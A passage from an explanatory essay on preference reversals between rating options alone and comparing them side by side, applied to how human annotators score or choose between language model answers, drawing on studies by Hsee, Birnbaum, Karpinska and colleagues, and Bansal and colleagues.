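The study also doesn't show that the response scale never matters. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic found a reversal between two tasks that both put the options side by side, and so did Nowlis and Simonson. Perhaps the scale and the mode both work partly by changing how much people compare the options. Pricing two gambles in a pair could have prompted people to compare them, while rating a set of microwaves did not. This would reconcile the gamble and microwave results, but it doesn't explain the reversal with candidates for an engineering job, because people can't match two candidates without comparing them.

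### Scoring and choosing between two model answers

Prices are an imperfect model for scores. A bet's prize is in dollars, which can pull a price in dollars upwards, but no quality of an answer comes in points from 1 to 7. People who name prices may also draw on market prices, which annotators don't have for answers. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* bases its theory on this use of market prices and limits its prediction to goods whose attributes are correlated with them. Even in the early gambling research, ratings of attractiveness followed the chances of winning, as choices did, and only prices followed the amounts of money. The experiments on matching and on microwaves are therefore better guides to annotation than the bets.

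If we extend the four accounts to annotation, they lead to different predictions about an annotator who sees two answers together and either scores both or picks one.

| Account | Would scores and choices agree? | What would count for more in choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Scale compatibility | Not always | Merits that are hard to turn into points |
| Prominence | Not always | The quality annotators consider most important |
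| Comparable and enriched attributes | Not always | Qualities that are easy to compare directly, such as length |
| Evaluation mode, as in the gambling study | Yes, apart from noise | Nothing, since the order changes only when annotators lose sight of the other answer |

Compatibility would matter most when guidelines tie scores to something countable. Suppose annotators start at 7 and subtract a point for each error or broken rule. They may count faults carefully but overlook merits that have no points attached, much as people pricing a long-shot bet start from the prize and adjust too little for the odds. Someone choosing between two answers has no number to start from, so a lively style or a helpful example could influence the choice more.

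An invented example shows how prominence can reverse a preference. Suppose Answer A has 8 out of 10 for accuracy and 5 for style, and Answer B has 6 and 8. If annotators give accuracy and style equal weight when they score the answers, A gets 6.5 and B gets 7. If they raise the weight on accuracy to 0.7 when they choose between the answers, A gets 7.1 and B gets 6.6, so A wins the comparison. The order changes once the weight on accuracy passes 0.6. The example assumes that annotators can tell how accurate each answer is. Annotators who cannot check the facts would have no judgment of accuracy to give the extra weight to.

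The peeling pair goes against two of these accounts. If following the instructions was the most important quality, prominence predicts that the side-by-side comparison should have favoured Response 1, whose scores suggested that it followed them better, but the annotators chose Response 2. A word limit is easy to compare precisely, so by Nowlis and Simonson's reasoning it should have counted for more in the comparison, and the charm of the story for more in the scores. Compatibility fits better, since the annotators who scored Response 2 listed the rules it broke. Evaluability also fits better, but one pair is not enough to decide between the two.

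In the earlier example of an accurate, plain answer and a less accurate, well-formatted one, prominence and evaluability both predict that the formatted answer will score higher when each is rated alone but lose when annotators choose between them, provided that annotators can recognise accuracy. The two accounts make different predictions when annotators score the answers side by side. If evaluability is the whole cause, these scores should favour the accurate answer, as choices do, but if prominence is the whole cause, they should favour the formatted answer, as separate scores do. On either account, a scale that records how strongly an annotator prefers one answer to the other should follow the choices, because Fischer and Hawkins found that such judgments, like choices, gave the most important attribute extra weight.

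## Rival explanations, and which judgment to trust

Psychologists have proposed at least four other reasons why people might rank options differently when they see them together than when they see them separately. Each would change how we read a disagreement between scores and comparisons. Hsee's study of two CD changers helps to distinguish these explanations. The reversal disappeared when Hsee told students, in one sentence, the usual range of sound distortion, and a general explanation has to account for that.

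### Want and should

Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni suggested in 1998 that people judging one option follow what they want, while people comparing options follow what they think they should do. In the study of neighbours and the vacant lot, equal treatment would be the "want" attribute and the participant's own payoff the "should" attribute. Someone who sees only the $600 settlement resents the neighbour's $800 and rates the settlement lower. If she sees both settlements, she notices that choosing equal treatment would cost her $100 and decides she should take the money. Hsee and colleagues presume that people follow their wants in separate evaluation because it gives them more leeway to do what they are inclined to do.

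They find the idea appealing for conflicts between money and fairness but raise two objections to it as a general theory. It is often hard to say in advance which attribute is the temptation and which is the duty. An employer might feel that she should hire the programmer with better grades, or the one with more experience. A researcher who decides after seeing the results can make the theory fit any outcome. The neighbours illustrate the problem, since many people would call money the temptation and fairness the duty.

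The other objection comes from the CD changer study. Learning the range of distortion sharply lowered the price that students offered for the worse-sounding changer when they saw it alone, even though knowing the range doesn't change what a buyer wants or thinks she ought to want.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because few people feel a conflict between what they want and what they should do when choosing a CD changer. A fairer test would be to tell people the usual size of settlements between neighbours. If the reversal survived, evaluability could not be the whole explanation. The closest to this is the study of job offers, in which MBA students already had a fair idea of salaries and still reversed their preferences. That is some evidence for the want/should explanation. Hsee and colleagues leave open whether one account or a mixture of the two explains such cases.

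The want-should account can be applied to model answers, though this is conjecture. An annotator may enjoy an answer that praises her plan but think she should prefer one that points out its flaw. She might score the flattering answer highly when she sees it alone, but find it embarrassing beside the critical one. Teaching her more about the subject would do little to reduce the difference between these judgments, because she already knows which answer is better for her.

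### Reasons people can defend

Li and Hsee (2019) distinguish evaluability from justifiability, which is how easily a person can defend letting an attribute influence her. An attribute can be easy to judge but hard to defend using. For example, an employer can see at once whether a candidate is good-looking, but would not want to give that as her reason for hiring him.

Choosing seems to make people look for reasons. Laran and Wilcox cite Dhar and Wertenbroch's finding that consumers choosing between options focus on ones they can justify, and so favour virtuous products over indulgent ones. Consumers deciding which options to reject think more about pleasure and favour the indulgent ones. But both groups see several options at once, so this is evidence about the effect of the task, and only indirectly about the effect of seeing options together.

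In the algebra given earlier, evaluability raises the factor for the hard attribute in joint evaluation, while justifiability would lower the factor for the easy one. Either change could produce a reversal, but varying one attribute at a time can distinguish them. Suppose two candidates have the same record and differ only in looks. If comparison just makes differences easier to judge, looks should matter at least as much when one employer sees both candidates as when different employers see one each. If comparison makes people ask whether they could defend their judgment, looks should matter less when one employer sees both.

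Justifiability doesn't explain the CD changer results. People aren't ashamed of wanting a machine that holds 20 discs, and the range sentence mainly affected students who saw one changer and had nothing to choose between. Justifiability therefore works better as an addition to evaluability than as a replacement for it.

### The other option as information

Sher and McKenzie argued in 2014 that a reversal between joint and separate evaluation can be rational, because people learn something about the world from the second option. A buyer who knows nothing about distortion has no reason to think 0.01 per cent is unusual. If she then sees a second CD changer with 0.003 per cent, she learns that much better machines exist.

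To see how this could work, suppose a buyer estimates the normal level of distortion by averaging the figures she has seen, or by taking the midpoint if she knows the range. The rule is hypothetical, but the figures are from Hsee.

| What the buyer knows | Her estimate of normal | Changer J (0.003%) | Changer S (0.01%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One changer | The figure in front of her | Normal | Normal |
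| Both changers | 0.0065% | Better by 0.0035 | Worse by 0.0035 |
| One changer and the range | 0.007% | Better by 0.004 | Worse by 0.003 |

A student gets almost the same view of the market from seeing the second changer as from reading the range, so having both adds little. This matches the results, in which the range mattered a great deal to students who saw one changer and much less to those who saw two.

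So this account passes the test, and for the CD changers it is hard to distinguish from evaluability, because in both the buyer lacks a standard and the other option supplies one. The two accounts make different predictions when the second option gives no information about the market. An experimenter could tell people that she had made up the second changer. A buyer who had been using it to learn about the market should then ignore it. If side-by-side comparison itself makes the difference matter, the reversal should still occur.

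Treating options as information may also explain Hsee and Leclerc's finding that two good products look less attractive together than apart, which evaluability does not explain. A buyer who sees two good products might reasonably conclude that good ones are common and that neither is special.

Sher and McKenzie's argument also bears on whether people who reverse have made a mistake. According to *Rational Choice in Context* (Sher, McKenzie and colleagues, 2022), calling a reversal a mistake assumes that people have the same information in each context and that there is a complete ranking of the options, so that one response is always best. If the contexts carry different information, different answers can both be sensible, and if the person has no settled ranking of the two options, neither answer need be wrong.

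The assumption of equal information is especially doubtful in the laboratory. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) point out that participants often judge unfamiliar or fictitious options and may look to the context for cues. Hsee's students, for example, had to rate a score on an exam that did not exist. The argument is weaker where people already know the market. The professional card dealers who undervalued the larger set in List's experiment had little to learn from seeing a second set. Their behavior is therefore as hard to explain on this account as on evaluability.

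In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (2025), McKenzie, Sher and others extend the same defence to failures of procedure invariance. They also report that people often see nothing unreasonable in responding differently to different descriptions of the same thing, and that hearing the arguments for and against does little to change their view. This suggests that the responses aren't slips people would correct on reflection, though it doesn't prove that they are rational.

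On this view, annotators who compare two answers and annotators who score only one can disagree without either group making an error, because only the first group knows what else the model could produce.

### When 9 is larger than 221

One rival explanation is that separate ratings from different people were never comparable. Birnbaum (1999) asked some people to rate how large the number 9 is, from 1 (very very small) to 10 (very very large), and asked others to rate 221 on the same scale. On average, 9 got the higher rating, though presumably nobody in either group believed that 9 was larger. Birnbaum's explanation was that 9 brings to mind small numbers, among which it is large, while 221 brings to mind three-digit numbers, among which it is small.

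If that happens with numbers, it could also happen with salaries, gifts and model answers. Each group would use the same scale but judge against its own context, so comparing the averages would show a preference that no single person held.

Birnbaum's experiment has not held up as an example of this. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, suspected that people had confused the rating scale with the set of numbers they were supposed to judge against. They repeated the question and changed only the way people gave their answers.

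| How people answered | Average for 9 | Average for 221 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10, first experiment | 6.10 | 4.51 |
| Slider with no numbers, first experiment | 2.61 | 3.79 |
| 1 to 10, second experiment | 6.03 | 4.31 |
| 1 to 1,000, second experiment | 29 | 218 |

In both experiments, the odd result appeared on the original scale and reversed on the others. In the first experiment, 60 of the 110 people who rated 9 from 1 to 10 gave it a 9. People rating 221 could give it a 221 only when the scale ran to 1,000, and more than half of them did.

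Birnbaum's warning still holds in a milder form. Using the slider, Leong and colleagues found that people rated 9 as larger than 009 (2.43 against 1.94), presumably because the zeros suggest a set of three-digit numbers. People also rated −2 as larger than 2 (2.37 against 1.58). Judging −2 requires thinking of negative numbers, and it is not especially small among those. The difference between 9 and 009 was modest, and the researchers had chosen both pairs because they carried strong cues. They had also considered 9 and 221 a plausible case before testing it, so intuition is a poor guide to when private contexts will differ enough to matter.

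The idea extends beyond numbers. Slovic and others found that adding a small possible loss to a gamble can make people rate it as more attractive, much like paying more for fewer dishes. Leong and colleagues cite evidence from McKenzie and Sher that people judge a gamble without a possible loss against other gambles without losses, and a gamble with a possible loss against others that have them.

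Private contexts are also consistent with the CD changer result, since a stated range gives every student the same context. But they are a less natural explanation there, because the students answered in dollars, and $256 means the same to everyone, whereas a rating of 5 may not. They are a more natural explanation for ratings of generosity. When people gave the friend with the $45 scarf a higher rating than the friend with the $55 coat, they may have thought her more generous, or they may have meant only that her gift was generous for a scarf. The very large replication can't show which they meant, because it used the same ratings.

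Scores for model answers are most likely to mislead when compared across prompts. Annotators will tend to judge two answers to the same question against similar things. But an annotator who gives a limerick a 6 and an explanation of tax law a 5 has not said that the limerick is better. Training a reward model directly on such scores still treats them as points on one scale. Comparing two answers to the same prompt avoids this problem.

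### The case for comparing

None of these explanations shows which judgment to trust. *Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) distinguishes internal from substantive inconsistency, following Kahneman and others. An internal inconsistency is a change in preference caused by something that should not matter. It shows that preferences are unstable, but not which of them is mistaken. A substantive inconsistency is a failure to choose what is best for someone, and finding one requires a standard outside the two judgments. A strict reversal between scores and comparisons is an internal inconsistency, so even in a large dataset it doesn't show a developer which format to trust.

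The usual advice is to compare options, because joint evaluation lets people see what they would give up and consider things they care about but could not judge from one option alone. Hsee and colleagues agree that joint evaluation is better in most cases. Their clearest examples are the ice cream and the dinnerware, where people who saw only one option paid more for less. These examples have an outside standard, since 8 ounces of ice cream is clearly more than 7.

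They also cite a study by Frisch and Jones, who asked people to recall one recent decision that had turned out very well or very badly and then questioned them about how they had made it. Whether people had considered alternatives separated the good decisions from the bad ones more strongly than anything else about the process. This is suggestive at best, because people may remember a decision that went well as better made than it was, and people with no good alternatives have both less to consider and worse prospects. Bohnet's experiment on hiring is better evidence, since the employers who compared candidates earned more.

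### Distinction bias

Comparing options side by side can make people overestimate how much some differences will affect their future happiness. They usually choose with several options in view but then live with only one, so they may care about differences they will never notice again. Hsee and Zhang call this distinction bias.

The theory assumes that in joint evaluation, happiness rises fairly steadily with the amount of a good thing, because each amount looks better than the one before. In separate evaluation, happiness usually follows the S-shaped curve described earlier, steep around a reference point and nearly flat elsewhere. Comparison should therefore exaggerate differences of degree, such as between gains of $2,000 and $4,000, but not differences of kind, such as between a gain and a loss.

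In Hsee and Zhang's first study, 249 students imagined that they wrote poems as a hobby and were trying to sell a book of them on campus. One group considered four possible sales figures together and predicted how happy each would make them, from 1 (extremely unhappy) to 9 (extremely happy). Four other groups each imagined a single figure.

| Copies sold | Happiness when students saw all four figures | Happiness when students saw one figure |
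|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who compared the sales figures thought that selling 240 copies would make them 5.2 points happier than selling 80. Between groups who each saw only one of those figures, the difference was 0.72 points and not statistically reliable. The difference between selling no copies and selling 80 was larger among students who didn't compare, at nearly 5 points, than among those who did, at 1.68.

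When Hsee and Zhang replaced copies sold with a professor's grade for the book, the curves for joint and separate evaluation almost coincided. Students know what a B is worth without seeing an A beside it. This result links distinction bias to evaluability, because comparison exaggerates only differences that people find somewhat hard to judge alone.

In the poem-book study, students who rated four outcomes on one scale had a reason to spread their answers across it, and they used nearly all of it, from 1.66 to 8.54. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how people fill in a scale, not how happy they expected to be. The students also only imagined the outcomes.

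Hsee and Zhang's third study avoids much of this trouble, because people chose and then ate something. The participants were 243 students at a university on the east coast of China. The options were to write about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or about a success while eating a 5-gram chocolate. Some students chose for themselves, and others chose for fellow students, with instructions to make them as happy as possible. Two more groups each received one of the options without knowing the other existed, and rated their experience from −4 to +4.

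In both groups of choosers, 65 per cent chose to write about a failure and get the bigger chocolate. Students who were assigned that option rated the experience −0.71 on average, compared with 2.41 for those assigned to write about a success and get the smaller chocolate.

| Effect on other students | Predicted by students who compared | Reported by students who had one option |
|---|---|---|
| Writing about a success | 2.13 | 2.29 |
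| Writing about a failure | −0.58 | −2.23 |
| Eating the 15 g chocolate | 2.67 | 1.65 |
| Eating the 5 g chocolate | 0.47 | 1.94 |

The choosers expected the larger chocolate to give far more pleasure than the smaller one, but it gave no more. They also underestimated how unpleasant it would be to write about a failure. Overestimating the chocolate doesn't fully explain their choice, because if the two predictions simply added up, the success with the small chocolate would have scored higher, at 2.60 against 2.09. Something else may have drawn people to the larger reward. Elsewhere in the paper Hsee and Zhang describe a tendency to favour whatever looks like the rational choice, such as a bigger chocolate shaped like a cockroach over a smaller one shaped like a heart.

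They checked whether people had knowingly chosen something other than happiness. In a further group of 33 students, 66 per cent predicted that the failure and the larger chocolate would make others happier, about the same share as had chosen that option. A separate experiment showed the same pattern. People offered a loud noise paired with a picture of a cute baby or a softer noise paired with a picture of an ugly adult chose the softer noise, but among people who experienced only one pairing, those who got the baby were happier.

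Distinction bias has only partly replicated. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated the poem-book study and a study of reading pleasant and unpleasant words with 824 people online. The poem-book result held, but the word result did not, since people who compared the tasks did not consistently overestimate the difference between 10 words and 25. They did not repeat the chocolate study, which is the strongest evidence that the bias leads to worse choices. Distinction bias is probably real for some differences of degree, but it is unclear how common it is.

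### What the judgment is for

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *On preferring A to B while also preferring B to A* that neither joint nor separate evaluation is better in general. Joint evaluation offers more information, but he calls the conclusion that it is therefore more reliable "far too simple", because comparison can give too much weight to a characteristic that hardly matters outside the comparison. He accepts that evaluability often causes reversals, which he finds in consumer behaviour, politics and law.

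Jian (2025), in *Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison*, raises a related philosophical problem for the orthodox theory of rational choice, which starts from comparisons between options. If the contrast with one option distorts a person's judgment of another, her comparisons are an unreliable basis for her preferences.

Much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "hard to judge alone". Hsee and colleagues imagine a shopper choosing between two pairs of loudspeakers. One pair is uglier but has very slightly less distortion, which he can hear only by switching between them in the shop. Comparison misleads him if he buys that pair, because he can't hear the difference at home and has to look at the ugly speakers every day. Distortion is hard for him to judge alone because the difference doesn't affect his experience without the other pair there. The effectiveness of a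 medicine is also hard for a patient to judge alone, but it affects her whether or not she can judge it, so comparing medicines could save her life.

Hsee and colleagues conclude that the better mode depends on the goal. Joint evaluation is probably better for finding the most valuable option. Separate evaluation may be better for finding the one a person will most enjoy, if she will experience it without the alternatives. They add that people sometimes go on comparing after they have chosen, as when a neighbour buys the other loudspeakers, and that enjoyment is not always the point of a decision. Hsee and Zhang use the same reasoning in their remedy for distinction bias, which is that people who want to predict how they will feel about an option should imagine having it without the others in view.

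The same mismatch can arise when one person judges on behalf of many. Shafir, cited by Hsee and colleagues, argues that people write policies and guidelines by comparing cases, although the cases they govern turn up one at a time. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler made a similar point about fairness: theorists compare scenarios and notice contrasts that ordinary consumers, who meet one price rise at a time, hardly consider. Likewise, someone who compares model answers may notice differences that a user who reads only one of them would hardly consider.

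Whether a side-by-side comparison is a good guide depends on the quality the reader is judging. A reader who asks for a birthday poem and gets a pleasant one loses little if she never sees a slightly wittier one, so scores given one at a time may come closer to her experience. But if she asks how much of a medicine to give a child, a wrong dose can do harm even if she is happy with the answer and gives it full marks. The fact that she sees only one answer is then a bad reason to judge it alone, and a comparison that prompts someone to check the dose is more useful than a score that matches her satisfaction.

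## What people's scores and choices of generated text show

The people in the earlier experiments judged options with a few printed attributes. Text is harder to control, and few researchers have changed only the evaluation mode when asking people to judge it. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) comes closest to a clean test. In that study, people scored short stories by a language model and by human writers, sometimes seeing one story at a time and sometimes seeing a model's story next to a human's.

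### Stories scored alone and side by side

Karpinska and colleagues took 200 story prompts from a Reddit forum where users write stories in response, along with one user's story for each prompt. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on other stories from the forum and had it write stories for the same prompts. They cut every story to at most 150 words.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, scored the stories from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability, with three workers scoring each story. In the separate condition, each worker saw only human stories or only GPT-2 stories, one per screen. In the joint condition, each screen showed the human story and the GPT-2 story for the same prompt, and the worker scored both. Nobody took part in more than one condition. Three groups of workers scored the human stories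 without the GPT-2 stories, on three different days. Three English teachers also scored all the stories, one at a time.

| | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, alone: human stories (three groups) | 3.86 to 4.00 | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.37 to 3.73 |
| Workers, alone: GPT-2 stories | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Workers, together: human stories | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
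| Workers, together: GPT-2 stories | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Teachers, alone: human stories | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers, alone: GPT-2 stories | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

Workers who saw one story at a time gave GPT-2's stories scores close to those for human stories. Averaged over the three groups, the human stories scored higher by 0.21 on coherence, 0.19 on relevance and 0.09 on likability. When workers saw both stories together, the gaps grew to 0.44, 0.79 and 0.49. Grammar scores showed no gap in either mode, probably because GPT-2's grammar was good.

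The researchers conclude that workers who saw only one kind of story could not reliably tell GPT-2's stories from human-written ones. That is slightly too strong. Three groups of workers scored the human-written stories, and GPT-2's stories scored reliably lower on coherence and relevance compared with the first group's scores, on relevance and likability compared with the second's, and on coherence alone compared with the third's.

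Most of the change between modes came from GPT-2's scores, which fell by 0.74 on relevance and by 0.43 on both coherence and likability. Scores for the human stories fell by at most 0.20. Three groups scored the human stories alone, answering the same questions about the same texts, so the differences between their averages give a rough measure of noise. Those differences were as large as 0.36 on likability and 0.25 on relevance. GPT-2's 0.74 fall in relevance is well outside that range, while its smaller falls are closer to it.

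Every worker used the same 1-to-5 scale, so a change of response scale cannot explain the wider gaps. The gaps are good evidence that seeing two texts together makes average scores more sensitive to differences in quality. They are not evidence of a reversal, which was unlikely with these materials. Under the evaluability account, a reversal requires a trade-off between qualities, and the human stories were at least as good as GPT-2's on all four.

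Even when workers saw both stories, they agreed little with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.10 or lower on every quality for GPT-2 stories. Averaging 600 scores can still reveal a gap that few single scores show.

It is also unclear whether evaluability caused the change. Relevance ratings changed most, yet relevance should be easy to judge alone because the prompt was on the screen. The teachers called it the easiest quality of the GPT-2 stories to score. Inattention may be part of the explanation, since about 42 per cent of the workers' ratings across the experiments came from people who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a task. A worker who skims one story may not notice that it has strayed from the prompt, but may notice when it appears beside a story that follows the prompt.

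Workers in the separate condition also saw only one kind of story. Those who scored only GPT-2 stories could come to accept incoherence as normal, and those who scored only human stories could take coherence for granted. Karpinska and colleagues suggest something similar when they attribute the result to differences in how workers calibrated the scale. Without a group that scored a mixture of human and GPT-2 stories one at a time, we cannot tell whether workers needed to see both stories together or only needed some experience of both kinds.

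The teachers' scores support the evaluability hypothesis, which predicts that experience can replace comparison because experts bring their own standard. The teachers never saw two stories together, but they separated human stories from GPT-2's more sharply than workers who did. Their relevance scores for human and GPT-2 stories differed by 1.28 points. Three other teachers hired on a freelancing site showed the same pattern.

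But the teachers scored all 200 human stories first and the GPT-2 stories a week later, so they had plenty of good stories to remember. They reported needing 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, while most workers scored only one or two. They also said that seeing the human stories alongside GPT-2's would have made scoring easier, but nobody tested whether it would have changed their scores.

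Two of the teachers reviewed 60 ratings on which they had disagreed most, without seeing their earlier scores. In about a fifth of these cases, one of them contradicted their own earlier judgment, which the researchers attributed to honest lapses. Any comparison between two formats has to allow for such lapses.

### Splitting the 60 per cent

The best-known figure for disagreement between human annotators' scores and their side-by-side choices comes from Bansal and colleagues, and it combines several things. The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small model even in 2023, and were at most 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) long. People may well judge the longer and better answers of current models differently, so the study is now mainly of historical interest. But we can use its published table to work out what the figure includes.

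One group of 13 annotators scored 1,000 answers from 1 to 7, and a different group of 13 compared the same answers in 500 pairs. The researchers averaged three people's scores for each answer and rounded the result to a whole number. They decided each comparison by majority vote among three people, picking at random if all three answered differently. They then turned each pair of scores into a verdict based on which was higher. The table shows the percentage of pairs with each combination of verdicts.

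| | Choice: equal | Choice: Response 1 | Choice: Response 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores: equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 | 40.8 |
| Scores: Response 1 higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 | 29.1 |
| Scores: Response 2 higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 | 30.0 |
| Total | 30.9 | 32.0 | 37.1 | |

The two formats gave the same result for 40.6 per cent of pairs. In 45.0 per cent, the outputs tied in one format but not in the other, and in 14.2 per cent, the preference reversed. These one-sided ties therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the disagreement.

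Scores produced more ties than choices did, 41 per cent against 31. Annotators gave about 80 per cent of the answers a score above 4, and many got a perfect 7, so most scores fell on the top three steps of the scale. Rounding the averages lost more detail. If three annotators give one answer 4, 4 and 5 and another 4, 5 and 5, the averages of 4.33 and 4.67 round to 4 and 5, and the second answer wins. If the scores are instead 4, 5 and 5 against 5, 5 and 6, the averages of 4.67 and 5.33 are twice as far apart, but both round to 5 and the answers tie.

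As earlier sections noted, evaluability and a coarse scale can each produce tie mismatches, and the table cannot separate the two causes.

The strict reversals, where the two formats produced different winners, are rarer but harder to dismiss. Both formats produced a winner in 41.5 per cent of the 500 pairs, or about 207. The winners differed in 14.2 per cent of all pairs, which is 34 per cent of those 207. If the scores did not predict the choices at all, the winners would have differed in about 50 per cent of them.

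The two formats agreed on 41 per cent of pairs, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance from their shares of ties and wins. This is a weak connection. The difference in format may have weakened it, or the judgments may have been so noisy that much better agreement was impossible.

### How much of it noise could explain

Suppose that in every pair one answer really is better, and that each format picks it with probability *p*. Suppose too that the two formats make their mistakes independently. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

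$$P(\text{disagree}) = p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

If a round of choices and a round of scores are each right 78 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, they disagree 2 × 0.78 × 0.22 = 34 per cent of the time. This is the rate in the human data, and the format need not have any effect to produce it. Two equally accurate rounds of choices would disagree just as often.

An accuracy as low as 78 per cent is plausible. If three annotators each pick the better answer 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right in 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78 per cent of cases. Annotators comparing two mediocre answers from a small model could easily be wrong 30 per cent of the time.

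The two formats can also differ in accuracy. If one is right 70 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent, they disagree in 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 34 per cent of pairs. A reversal rate therefore doesn't show whether one format is better than the other.

The study's one direct check on noise is the 62.7 per cent agreement mentioned earlier between one annotator's choices and the combined choices of three others. That figure gives half credit when only one side declared a tie. By the same rule, scores and choices agreed 63.1 per cent of the time (40.6 + 45.0 ÷ 2), about as often as the one annotator agreed with the other three.

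This result makes noise a serious explanation, but the format may also have had a real effect. The check between annotators compared one person with three, while the comparison between formats compared three people's scores with three people's choices. Combining several people's judgments reduces noise, so if the format made no difference, agreement between formats should have been somewhat higher than 62.7 per cent. The measure is also lenient, because unrelated formats with these shares of ties would reach about 56 per cent.

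Bansal and colleagues recalculated the disagreement with four different selections of three annotators and found that it varied little, with a standard deviation of 1.6 per cent. They take this as a sign that the result is robust. The rate of disagreement is stable, but random noise would also produce a stable rate, just as a coin lands heads about half the time in every batch of 500 tosses.

### Close pairs and conflicting stories

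If noise causes the reversals, they should occur mainly between answers of similar quality, and the study has some evidence that they did. When both formats produced the same winner, its score was 1.58 points higher on average. When they produced different winners, the gap was 1.28 points, almost the same as the 1.29-point gap between answers that annotators called equal when comparing them.

Rounded scores must differ by at least one point for one answer to win, so the answers in a typical reversed pair were one point apart. People scoring the same answer typically differed by about as much, 1.08 points.

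Annotators' choices were also less one-sided on pairs where the formats disagreed. Bansal and colleagues counted each of four annotators' choices as +1 for one answer, −1 for the other and 0 for a tie, and used the totals to measure how far the votes leaned one way. The measure was 0.50 for pairs on which the formats agreed and 0.36 for the rest. They call it a "variation score", although a higher value means that the annotators varied less.

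The algebra given earlier also produces reversals only when the two answers are fairly well matched, so a close match doesn't prove that a reversal is noise. But evaluability can produce clear preferences in opposite directions, with most scorers favouring one answer and most choosers the other. The programmer and dinnerware examples showed roughly that pattern in separate evaluation. This study found weak preferences in both formats, as noise would produce.

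Bansal and colleagues propose a different explanation, that annotators attend to different qualities in each format. They write in the abstract that people score denser responses higher but prefer accuracy when comparing. But their account of the main worked example, the pair of questions about peeling an orange, gives density the opposite role. They say that annotators chose Response 2 for its density and that scorers penalised it for being dense.

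None of the annotators who judged the peeling pair used the word "density". Those who preferred Response 2 said it made more sense and managed to turn the task into a riddle. The scorers complained about its length and the rules it broke. The researchers seem to have supplied the common label themselves, so these comments cannot support either account of that label.

Another of their examples looks much more like noise. The prompt asked for a question about how often an event happens, based on a sentence about a counter-attack with Dayak warriors in Sarawak. Response 1 asked how often the counter-attack was likely to happen, and Response 2 asked how frequently the warriors had counter-attacked. Scorers gave Response 1 scores of 6, 7 and 5 and Response 2 scores of 7, 6 and 7, so Response 2 averaged 0.67 points higher. The annotators who compared the two preferred Response 1 by two votes to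 one, so one changed vote would have reversed the comparison.

The written explanations give some indirect support for evaluability. In another example, where the formats agreed, Bansal and colleagues found that people explaining a comparison wrote more and analysed the differences between the answers. People explaining a score usually noted that the answer followed the instruction, or named a single fault. We would expect this if a second answer helps people see what the first one lacks. But the sample was 50 prompts, and a longer explanation doesn't show that the judgment changed.

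Length, which may be hard to judge, appears to have played no part. The answers people preferred in comparisons and the answers they rejected both averaged 49.5 words. Length also differed little between answers that scored 3, which averaged 49.7 words, and answers that scored 7, which averaged 48.3. So reversals probably didn't favour longer or shorter answers by much. All the answers were short, however, and length may matter more when one reply takes a paragraph and another fills a page.

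### When averages and majorities disagree

The two formats can also produce different winners even if no annotator changes her mind, because researchers usually average scores but count choices as votes. Suppose three annotators give these invented scores, and each would choose the answer she scored higher.

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.67 |
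| Answer B | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4.67 |

Answer A wins the vote two to one, but Answer B's average score is a full point higher. Unlike the vote, the average reflects how strongly the third annotator disliked Answer A. This would count as a strict reversal in the data on the 500 pairs. It is not known how many of the roughly 71 reversals arose this way, and this is harder to find out because different people supplied the scores and the choices.

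Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, object more generally to averaging. Researchers who rank language models by average score treat the scores as measurements of how much value an annotator gets from each text. That works only if the steps on the scale are equal, annotators use the scale in the same way, and a person's preference between two models follows the average value of their outputs.

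Even with one annotator and equal steps between scores, rounding can reverse the order of two models. Suppose she judges quality precisely on a scale from 0 to 5 but has to report a whole number and always rounds up. Model X writes only stories worth 2.9, so each scores 3. Half of Model Y's stories are worth 2.1 and score 3, and the other half are worth 3.1 and score 4. Model X's stories are worth more on average, 2.9 against 2.6, but Model Y has the higher average score, 3.5 against 3.

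In general, let *u* be the average true value of a model's stories and *r* the average amount that rounding adds. If X is truly better, the scores reverse the order when

$$u_X - u_Y < r_Y - r_X$$

In the example, X leads by 0.3, but rounding adds 0.9 to Y and only 0.1 to X, a difference of 0.8. Rounding up never adds a full point, so it can reverse the order of two models only if their true averages are less than a point apart. Researchers often compare models that close.

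This argument applies to averages over many texts. When one annotator scores one pair of answers, rounding up can produce a tie but never a reversal, because a better answer can't round to a lower number than a worse one. Rounding therefore helps explain the tie mismatches in the human data more directly than the strict reversals.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also tested their objection. They gave 90 crowd workers stories written for five prompts, with one story per prompt from each of four sizes of GPT-3 (an OpenAI model from 2020) and a human writer. The workers scored the stories from 1 to 5 and estimated the chance, from 0 to 100 per cent, that one writer was better than another. The researchers expected workers to prefer each larger GPT-3 model to the next smaller one, to prefer the human to the smallest model, and to be indifferent between the human and the largest.

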